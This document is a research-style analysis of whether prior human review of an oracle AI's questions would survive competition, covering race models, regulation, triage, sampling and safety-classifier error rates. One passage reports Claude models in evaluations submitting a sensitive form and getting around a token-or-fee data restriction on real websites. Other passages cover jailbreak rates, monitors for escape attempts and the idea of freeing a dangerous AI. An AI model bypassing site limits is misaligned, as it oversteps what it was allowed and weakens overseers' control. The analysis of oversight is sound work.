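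The comparison is weaker for judging the questions, because a database only returns stored records. An FBI search can seriously harm an innocent person by exposing their private life, but it can't produce a design for a weapon nobody has thought of. The attorney knows what kind of material the search will return, whereas a reviewer often can't predict what an oracle's answer will contain.

The attorneys also apply a legal standard that is far clearer than a test of whether a question is dangerous. Written guidance, worked examples and court rulings show them how to use it. But in 2018, ten years after Section 702 became law, the court found that the FBI and the Justice Department understood the standard's requirements differently. An oracle's reviewers would have to judge possible harms in many fields, and would probably work for years without a body of past decisions to guide them.

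An oracle's operators would also find it much harder to tell whether approval was working. In 2021 nearly one in ten of the FBI searches that auditors reviewed failed the legal test, so the auditors could see an improvement within a year. Dangerous questions to an oracle would probably be too rare to reveal an improvement that quickly, so its operators would have to rely on planted test questions.

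## Whether rival developers and states would bypass slow review

If two developers are competing and only one has a panel approve its questions, that one will usually work more slowly. The argument that it will then give up the panel has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that skips review gets answers sooner.
2. Getting answers sooner gives it a large advantage.
3. At least one rival is close enough to overtake a developer that slows down.
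4. No enforceable rule makes all of them review their questions.
5. So developers drop the review, or fall behind those that never had one.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that a race rewards developers for cutting corners. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, doubt that oracles, AIs that only answer questions, will stay that way for long, because an AI that can act is more useful to its owners. One of their examples is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. They expect the same to happen wherever rivals compete for high stakes and must decide quickly. In some missile defence systems, the operator already has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also cite the economist James Miller's point that a person who is dying or losing a war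 might sensibly free a dangerous AI for even a small chance of rescue.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about "tool" AIs, which give people information and leave the decisions to them. The argument relies partly on Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the software can never more than double the speed. The benefit of removing the human therefore grows as the AI improves. If a project needs eight days of work and two days of review, dropping the review saves a fifth of the time. If a better AI cuts the work to two days, dropping the review saves half.

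Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns more from each. Prior review takes this choice away, since a person has to approve every follow-up question. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters could slow the move from tools to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

Trading and missile defence are extreme cases, though, because their programs have to act within a second, which is too fast for a review panel. The questions people want to put to an oracle are mostly about research, where a delay of a day or two may matter little. Whether rivalry would lead developers and states to bypass review of these questions depends on how long review takes and how close the rivals are.

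### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of developers who compete by taking risks. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *m*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *q*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *q*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

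A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For the developer of an oracle, *q* might represent how carefully the developer reviews the questions put to it.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *q*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning is worth *q* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *q*(1 − *e*), so the change gains it *qe* × ε/*m*. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra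 risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams go on cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, at

*q* = *m*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *m* is at least *en*. With *m* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The calculation changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *q*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *q* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *q* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *q*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to compete as long as *q* − Δ is no more than *q*(1 − *e*), or equivalently, *q* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to compete. In this version, a developer's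 lead limits how many precautions it can take, and a developer with a very small lead can take hardly any.

There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With *m* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
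| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all take the same moderate risk. A team takes a large risk if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads and the runner-up is close.

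Both results have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the teams are safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own capability. With two teams and both *m* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, additional teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

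AI developers today are fairly close to the situation in the last column of the table, because anyone can look up how the leading public models score on standard tests. But they don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are.

The model leaves out some reasons for caution. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a collection of LessWrong discussions, points out that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The model also leaves out a reason for recklessness, because it treats every disaster as equally bad for the winner and everyone else, while a developer that asks an oracle how to ruin a competitor expects to benefit from the answer. Finally, the model's race ends once, and the losers then get no more than bystanders, whereas developers who release a new AI model every few months can fall behind and catch up again.

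### How long a lead lasts

A developer's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the capability that the developer has now. Suppose the lead is *L* months and both would otherwise progress at the same speed. If review makes each step take (1 + *s*) times as long, the developer makes only *t*/(1 + *s*) months' worth of progress in *t* months. The rival makes *t* months' worth but starts *L* behind. It catches up when

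*t* − *L* = *t*/(1 + *s*),

which gives

*t* = *L*(1 + *s*)/*s*.

The developer spends a share *s*/(1 + *s*) of its time on review, so its lead lasts for *L* divided by that share.

| Slowdown *s* | Share of time spent on review | A six-month lead lasts | A three-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 60 months | 30 months |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
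| 4 | 80% | 7.5 months | 3.75 months |

A rival needs time *L* to catch up with a developer that has stopped completely, so the lead lasts at least *L*, however slow the review.

The slowdown depends mainly on how many questions have to wait for earlier answers. The earlier chain of 20 questions with two-day waits adds 40 days to a year of 250 working days, so *s* is 0.16 and a six-month lead lasts more than three and a half years. With a chain of 125 questions, *s* is 1 and the lead lasts a year. If the panel cut the wait to half a day, *s* would fall to 0.25 and the lead would last two and a half years. Extra reviewers may therefore be worth more to a developer in a race than the break-even rule for single questions suggests.

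The formula assumes that the developer would otherwise be no faster than its rival, which may be wrong if only the developer has an oracle. If the oracle makes research 50% faster, and review makes each step take 25% longer, the developer still extends its lead. Even with *s* = 1, a six-month lead would last two years. The developer risks being overtaken only if review takes away more speed than the oracle adds.

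Gwern's point about Amdahl's law works in the other direction. If AI makes the rest of the research four times faster for everyone, and the panel still needs two days for each question, an *s* of 0.25 rises to 1. The developer can keep its lead only by speeding up the review as well.

### How close the rivals are

One way to measure the gap between developers is to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. The makers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was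 177 days behind.

If review doubled the time each step takes, a rival that skipped review would erase a lead of about three months in six months. To stay ahead for two years, a developer with that lead could spend only about an eighth of its time on review.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would take. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. I wouldn't rely on that, because the lags Raschka gives for individual models at release range from 64 to 175 days and don't fall steadily, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

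These figures probably understate how far ahead a developer with an oracle would be. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an oracle dangerous enough to need a panel might well be private. The comparisons also do not show how far apart the leading proprietary developers are, which matters more if the nearest rival is another closed laboratory.

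Part of the followers' speed may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), found that the practice has spread from Chinese universities into ordinary industrial use. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

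A reviewed oracle would give rivals very little to copy. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to train an Alibaba model. The panel of twelve can approve only 5,000 questions a year, and the answers would go to a small group of users. To supply one such project, someone would have to leak almost all the answers the oracle produced that year.

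If the American official is right, prior review slows the developer's rivals as well as the developer. With *s* = 0.25, the developer works at 80% of its unreviewed speed. If losing access to the answers from the developer's system slowed a rival by 20% or more, the rival would never catch up. If the people close to the Chinese developers are right, the effect is smaller and the lead runs out. The effect would also be smaller if the developer kept selling a weaker public version of the system, or if the rival could copy from another company.

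It is less clear how large an advantage a few months' lead gives. The race model assumes that the winner takes everything, but customers don't seem to give all their business to the leader. According to Mozilla, the best open model trailed the leader by three points on a standard index at 60% of the price, and either kind of model could handle tasks of less than eight hours. A developer that sells to such customers could lose first place for a while and stay in business. This would not hold if a small lead let a developer improve its AI faster than anyone else and keep extending its lead, or if it let an army win a war.

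### Do developers accept safety costs without a law?

A case from October 2026 counts against the argument's assumption that competitors drop any precaution that slows them down unless a rule stops them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic thought the real-world effects were minimal.

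Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension covers all of these evaluations until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Without live web tests, Anthropic presumably learns more slowly how its models behave there. It accepted this disadvantage even though no law required it to and its competitors didn't have to do the same.

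This shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow itself down, but the sacrifice was small compared with what prior review would require. The slowdown was temporary and affected the company's own tests, so no customer had to wait. Anthropic also had to brief the White House and notify each agency involved, and it may have feared consequences worse than slower testing. A panel that held up every question, including those that give the developer an advantage over competitors, would require a much larger sacrifice with no end date.

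Anthropic's other safeguards suggest that developers prefer safeguards that add little delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated filter, or classifier, that checks for a model trying to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The filter blocks the step, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to approve the thousands of ordinary steps. Anthropic similarly replaced most of its coding agent's permission prompts with an automated check.

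Competition may therefore affect how developers spend on safety more than how much they spend. They may keep paying for fast automated checks but refuse to wait for a committee's review.

### Common rules

A rule that slowed every developer equally would not change who was ahead, so the pressure to skip review would largely disappear. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills to regulate the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with tests for advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones.

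The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but not for individual questions. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to prior review. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, which matters for an oracle that is never sold. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Although the bill doesn't specify this, CAISI could perhaps use that power to require a person to approve each question, at least for questions about AI research. But Hashim and colleagues read the clause mainly as a way to ban fully automated AI research.

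Another part of the same bill could help more by letting CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If every developer had to stay under the same limit, one that skipped review would gain little, because it couldn't use the extra speed. The bill's liability rules would probably help less. They cover unintended actions that a model takes against other people, and an oracle takes no actions, so someone harmed by a person following an oracle's advice might have no claim.

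Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. A developer with a three-month lead can stay ahead for that long only if it spends no more than a sixth of the time on review. Audits could start sooner, because a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors could check whether a developer reviews its questions as promised, though they wouldn't approve questions.

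American law also does not bind laboratories in China. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an international agreement, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The six countries and ten companies that signed promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and made no promises about the questions people put to a model.

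Talks between the US and Chinese governments haven't reached that level of detail either. In Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, American officials complained about distillation. Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) adds that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Even a written version would cover only decisions to act, so a general staff could still ask an oracle for a war plan without anyone reviewing the question.

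So as they stand, none of these measures would require review of individual questions, and only the SAFE AI Act would give someone the power to order it.

A treaty on prior review would also be very hard to enforce. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Miller's argument that if countries can develop AI secretly in violation of a treaty, most of them may do so. Questions are harder to detect than a large data centre because each is only a few lines of text, and to verify that a rival had reviewed them all, inspectors would have to see its government's most secret questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favour regulation in general, because many technologies are under international rules and they think an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

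A rule can help even if it doesn't bind everyone. *ai arms race* suggests adding a government regulator to the race model, and a simple version is easy to work out. Take two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, with *m* and *e* equal to 1. Without a rule, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose the law forces one team to be completely safe, and the other knows it. If the free team chooses safety level *q*, it wins with probability 1 − *q*²/2. Its average payoff is *q*(1 − *q*²/2), which is highest when *q* is about 0.82. The free team has less reason to cut corners because its rival has to be completely safe. It wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

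The regulated team wins less often, but it does better on average than in the free race (0.33 compared with 0.25), because half its victories no longer end in disaster. It would do even better by secretly breaking the rule, so someone has to check that it complies. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, especially that both teams consider a disaster equally bad, but they suggest that the objection that rivals won't be bound by national rules is weaker than it sounds.

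### When a few questions carry most of the value

A developer may not need fast answers to most of its questions. If a few questions are worth far more than the rest, it can submit only those, have the panel review them carefully, and fall only slightly behind a rival that asks all of its questions.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions it wants to ask in a year, and the value of each is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second is worth half as much as the first and the tenth a tenth as much. The panel of twelve can review only 5,000, or one in twenty. If those are the most valuable ones, they account for about 75% of the total value. If value were instead inversely proportional to the square of the rank, they would account for more than 99.9%.

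This reply works well for work such as vaccine design, where one good answer may be worth more than a thousand small ones, but it fails for trading, where the profit comes from millions of decisions that are each worth very little. In research, it is hard to know in advance which questions are valuable. A chemist may need to ask fifty minor questions about a new material before reaching the right one, and a rival who can ask those fifty in an afternoon will reach it sooner. Sending the minor questions to a weaker AI would help only if that AI could answer them.

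### A short period of sole possession

Some supporters of oracles don't expect the review to last for years. They think a developer needs to be the only one with an oracle for just a limited time, which it can use to make the world safer before others catch up. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the first team with a question-answering AI could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a more dangerous one.

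The lead formula partly supports this, since a developer with a six-month lead could review every question for at least six months without being overtaken, even if it made no further progress. In that time, the panel of twelve could approve about 2,500 questions, and with two-day waits the longest chain would have about 62 steps. That might be enough if the plan is to find weaknesses in important software and have them repaired. It seems a small number for working out how to make all later AI systems safe, since each answer would raise new questions.

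The plan to stop all rivals conflicts with one of the panel's purposes, which is to refuse questions that would give the asker power over everyone else. "How can we prevent every other country from building an AI?" is clearly such a question. If the panel approves it because the developer means well, the review no longer protects anyone from the developer. Rivals who learned of the plan would also have a strong reason to hurry. In the race model, this corresponds to greater enmity, which makes all the teams take greater risks.

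The first developer could make more modest use of the period by developing and sharing defences, which would threaten rivals less. But once several organisations have oracles, safety depends on the least careful of them, and the first developer's panel has no control over the others.

### Where a refused asker can go

Even if every developer kept its panel, someone whose question was refused could put it to an open-weight model. They could run the model on a private or rented computer, where no panel would see the question and the model's makers could not withdraw the model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A national ban would not remove the copies people already have.

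Refusing a question keeps the answer from the asker only until an open-weight model can supply it. If the oracle is three months ahead of the best open-weight model, the refusal may work for about three months. Refusing a question that an open-weight model can already answer achieves nothing, so the panel would save time by checking for this before a long review.

The possibility also changes the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, reviewing a question cost $20,600 and avoided $80,000 of expected harm. If three quarters of the refused askers later do the same harm with the help of an open model, the review avoids only $20,000 of harm, which is less than it costs.

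A delay of a few months can still be valuable if someone uses it. If someone asks how to break into a widely used program, the panel can pass the idea to the program's makers, who may repair the flaw before an open model finds it. But if the question is how to make a virus spread more easily, three months won't be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Refusing such questions protects people for long only if the oracle is years ahead of open models.

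## Reviewing only some questions by triage and random sampling

A panel that can't read every question has to choose which ones to read. Under triage, a person or a program sorts incoming questions by apparent risk and sends only the suspicious ones to the reviewers. The sorter can miss a dangerous question, which then reaches the oracle unread. It can also wrongly flag a harmless question, which takes up the reviewers' time and makes the asker wait.

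### An example with 10,000 questions a day

Suppose 10,000 questions arrive every day of the year, and one of them is dangerous. The sorter catches 95% of dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags

0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101 questions.

That is five times what a panel can read at 20 questions a day. For the panel to keep up with the flagged questions, the false-flag rate would have to fall below (20 − 0.95)/9,999, or about 0.19%. That would leave no spare capacity, and keeping the average delay at half a day would require a rate of about 0.17%.

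The sorter also misses one dangerous question every 20 days, or about 18 a year. If the panel stops 80% of the dangerous questions it reads, the sorter and the panel together stop 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of all dangerous questions, and about 88 a year reach the oracle.

Triage makes dangerous questions easier for reviewers to spot. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and dangerous questions are about a hundred times more common among flagged questions than among all questions.

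The operators could cut false flags by making the sorter less sensitive, but it would then miss more dangerous questions. In the earlier model of suspicion scores, a sorter with these error rates scores dangerous questions, on average, about four standard deviations higher than harmless ones. Raising its threshold until false flags fall to 0.19% lowers the share of dangerous questions it catches from 95% to about 86%, and misses rise from 18 a year to 51.

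A second sorter can reduce either the panel's load or the number of dangerous questions missed, depending on how the operators combine the two. Suppose both have the error rates above and err independently. If a question goes to the panel only when both flag it, the panel gets about two a day, but the sorters miss 36 dangerous questions a year. If one flag is enough, they miss about one a year, but the panel gets 200 questions a day. Sorters trained on similar examples will share many of their errors, so the real gains would be smaller.

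### What a random sample can find

The panel could also read a random 1% of the questions that the sorter didn't flag, which would add about 100 reviews a day. The sorter lets through 0.05 dangerous questions a day, and the sample would include 1% of those, or about one every five and a half years.

Reviewers would find far more missed questions by reading those that came closest to being flagged than by spending the same hours on a random sample. In the model of suspicion scores, reading the closest 100 a day would turn up a missed question about every 45 days. But this works only for dangers that the sorter partly recognises. The main reason to take a random sample is that it doesn't depend on the sorter's judgment.

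A random sample can also put an upper limit on the share of unflagged questions that are dangerous. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged questions and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all unflagged questions are dangerous.

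For rare dangers this limit is too loose to be useful. After a year, the panel would have read about 36,000 unflagged questions. If none were dangerous, the share could still be as high as 1 in 12,000, or 0.8 missed questions a day. If one dangerous question arrived each day, the sorter could miss four out of five and the panel could still see only clean samples for a year. Confirming the true rate of about 1 in 200,000 would take roughly 600,000 reviews, or 16 years of sampling. Planted test questions would measure the sorter's misses much faster, at least for the kinds of danger testers can think of.

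Sampling works much better for common errors. If 2% of askers misstate the purpose of their question, a sample of 1,000 will estimate that share to within about one percentage point. Mislabelled searches at the FBI were common enough for its auditors to measure this way.

### Deterring askers

A random check can also discourage people who know that their question breaks the rules. Let *c* be the chance that the panel reads the question, *s* the chance that it recognises the danger, *F* the penalty and *G* what the asker expects to gain. Someone who weighs these up has a reason not to ask if

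*c* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

If a panel reviews a random 1% of questions and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones it sees, a dangerous question has a 0.8% chance of being detected, and the penalty must be at least 125 times the gain to deter someone from asking it. If losing their job and their access would cost an employee $500,000, that prospect deters them only from questions worth less than $4,000 to them. To deter someone who stands to gain $1 million, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million, which hardly anyone could pay.

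The threat is greater for people who break the rules repeatedly. Someone who asks 100 forbidden questions has a 55% chance of detection, so the same $500,000 penalty would outweigh a total gain of up to about $275,000. The threat does nothing to stop someone who doesn't realise that a question is dangerous, and probably little to stop a terrorist or spy who expects to be gone before anyone investigates.

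The operators also have to decide whether reviewers read the sampled questions before or after the oracle answers them. Reviewers who read them first can stop a dangerous one, but they see only one in a hundred of all the questions asked. Reading them afterwards delays nobody, but by then the asker has the answer, and a penalty can't undo that. A late review can still limit the harm if the asker needs months to act on the answer.

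### Output checking in secure data centres

The closest working practice to triage of an oracle's questions comes from centres that let researchers analyse confidential records, such as hospital or tax files, but not take them away. Before a table or graph leaves the centre, staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person. For example, a table might fail if it counts only two patients with a rare disease in a small town.

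In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie apply categories from factory management to these requests. They estimated each category's share of requests from their own experience.

| Class | Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | A simple table with large counts | A program, or staff with little training |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | A table with a count below the usual minimum | Staff who know the data |
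| Strangers | 1–2% | A type of statistic that the centre has never seen | Technical experts |
| Aliens | No estimate | A request to take out individual records | Managers |

A stranger should ideally appear only once, because the expert who reviews it also decides how staff should treat that type of output in future, which saves later work. For instance, a centre that received its first heat map could class all later heat maps as runners.

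Alves and Ritchie favour strict rules of thumb with a way to ask for exceptions. A centre might require at least ten people behind every number in a table, but let a researcher argue for a smaller count if the result is harmless and important and the researcher seldom asks for exceptions. Without exceptions, the centre would have to set a lower minimum to avoid blocking useful work. An oracle's operators could copy this by using a very cautious sorter and letting askers request human review when a flagged question really matters to them.

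The evidence on cost is encouraging but limited. Alves and Ritchie report, based on conversations and presentations at the time, that Britain's Office for National Statistics, which uses this approach, released more outputs at much lower staff cost than comparable European centres in 2008–2010. Norway's microdata.no has no human checkers and blocks any output for which it has no rule. At first, it required at least 1,000 observations for a table. LISSY, which gives access to international income data, handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff. It applies strict rules automatically and can send a job to a person, but users are encouraged to rewrite their request instead of waiting.

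At OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, two trained checkers independently review each request and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it, according to Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*. Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) counts 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. The checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within a week. Of 75 requests that the checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes, while the few that took between 30 and 40 minutes took up just over 30% of the checkers' time. Most checks still take under half an hour, according to Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

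Even at this speed, the data centres' method of sorting would send an oracle's panel more questions than it could review. If 10% of 10,000 daily questions needed human judgment, and two people spent ten minutes each on every one, the reviews would take about 330 person-hours a day, while the panel of twelve has 60. The data centres' checkers also have an easier task than the panel, because they examine the finished table for one well-understood kind of harm.

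### AI help for reviewers

Several British data centres have tried partly automated checking with software called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), which tests each table or graph as the researcher produces it. According to *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022), the software marks each output as a pass, a fail or in need of review. A pass means only that the output meets the minimum standards that staff would otherwise check by hand, and a person still makes the decision.

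One of the centres, in the Grampian region of Scotland, ran the software on past projects and compared the results with its human checkers' decisions. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that the centre found the software as accurate as a person, but they give no error rates. They say output checks can take over ten days at the busiest centres, so even a modest saving in staff time would help.

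Some of the saving comes from letting researchers correct errors before they submit anything. About a fifth of rejected outputs at OpenSAFELY fail because the researcher hid small counts incorrectly (OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*), and a program can easily spot many such mistakes. Similarly, software could immediately warn an oracle's users if a question is too long or doesn't state its purpose.

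SACRO follows fixed rules and involves no AI. An AI assistant for the panel could do more, such as summarising background documents or finding an asker's earlier questions on the same subject. To read all 101 flagged questions in the example, the panel would have to cut review time per question from three person-hours to about 36 person-minutes. The assistant might make that possible if most of the three hours goes on background reading.

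Reviewers may stop looking for dangers that the assistant hasn't pointed out. Suppose a panel stops 80% of dangerous questions without an assistant. With an assistant that correctly flags 70% of them, the panel stops 95% of the flagged questions but only 40% of the rest. That is 78.5% overall, slightly fewer than before, although the work goes faster and probably feels more thorough. These numbers are invented, but the operators could measure the real ones by planting test questions for which the assistant gives no warning.

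SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) recommends that centres monitor the error rates of both people and machines. It also calls removing human oversight "neither feasible nor desirable", although it describes outputs as the least risky part of a data centre's work.

### Error rates of AI companies' classifiers

AI companies already sort questions on a far larger scale. They use automated filters, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Most of the published results concern biological and chemical weapons.

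The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refused 0.38% of harmless requests. It also cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which works in two stages. The first stage screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute, and a more capable classifier examines whatever it flags. The United Nations University reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

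At those rates, the first stage would flag about 550 of the 10,000 daily questions in the example, and the second would leave about five for the panel. So automated sorting can reduce the load to one that a small panel could handle.

An oracle's questions would be harder to sort than ordinary traffic, though. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the system's first version, reports more false flags on harder questions, with 1.5% in a general chemistry test and 26% in a graduate-level one. At 26%, the sorter would flag 2,600 questions a day. Larger classifiers did better on these questions, so the problem may shrink. But the system covers only a few kinds of weapon, and covering other dangers, such as market manipulation, would add more false flags.

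It is harder to say how many dangerous requests the newer system misses. People made about 198,000 attempts to break it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. That is good evidence that an attacker would have to work hard, but it doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that get through.

Cunningham and colleagues also found, in an earlier test, that a classifier that read the question and answer together had less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as a pair of classifiers that read them separately. A panel that sees only the question lacks this advantage.

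OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design. Its July 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent gives each stage's recall, the share of the target material that the stage catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The first stage looks for anything about biology and had 96% recall and 74% precision. The second looks for dangerous help among the biology conversations and had 84% recall and 65% precision on a set of deliberately hard cases.

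Precision on a test set can be very misleading about real use because it depends on how common dangerous questions are. If half the hard cases were dangerous, those figures imply that the second stage wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If only 1 in 10,000 equally hard questions were dangerous, its precision would fall from 65% to about 0.02%.

Other tests measure how often AI models refuse dangerous and harmless biology requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* finds that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for biological and chemical capability, so the third of high-risk prompts it did not refuse matters. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models genetic sequences, some of which encoded toxins. The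 table shows what would happen if the sorter in the example had the same error rates as the models in these tests.

| Sorter | Dangerous questions caught | Harmless questions flagged | Flags per day | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 95% | 1% | 101 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (SecureBio) | 66% | 1% | 101 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*BioFirewall*) | 76% | 7% | 661 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BioFirewall*) | 83% | 38% | 3,760 | 63 |

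The comparison is rough. A model's refusal isn't the same as a judgment that a request is dangerous, and harmless genetic sequences resemble toxins more closely than everyday questions resemble dangerous ones. Results also vary widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences in *BioFirewall*. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven of the models refused only 9% to 73% of the time. Its automatic scoring may have missed some refusals. Even so, operators would be unwise to assume that a sorter catches 95% before testing it on their own questions.

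### Sending flagged questions to a weaker AI

Another AI model can answer a flagged question so that it doesn't have to wait for a person. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer most flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic told users whenever this happened and said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

Diversion makes false flags less disruptive, because the asker immediately gets an answer that may be good enough. The operators can therefore use a much more sensitive sorter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. At launch the company blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise classifier cut biology diversions by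 about 85% in August, though many professional research questions still went to a weaker model.

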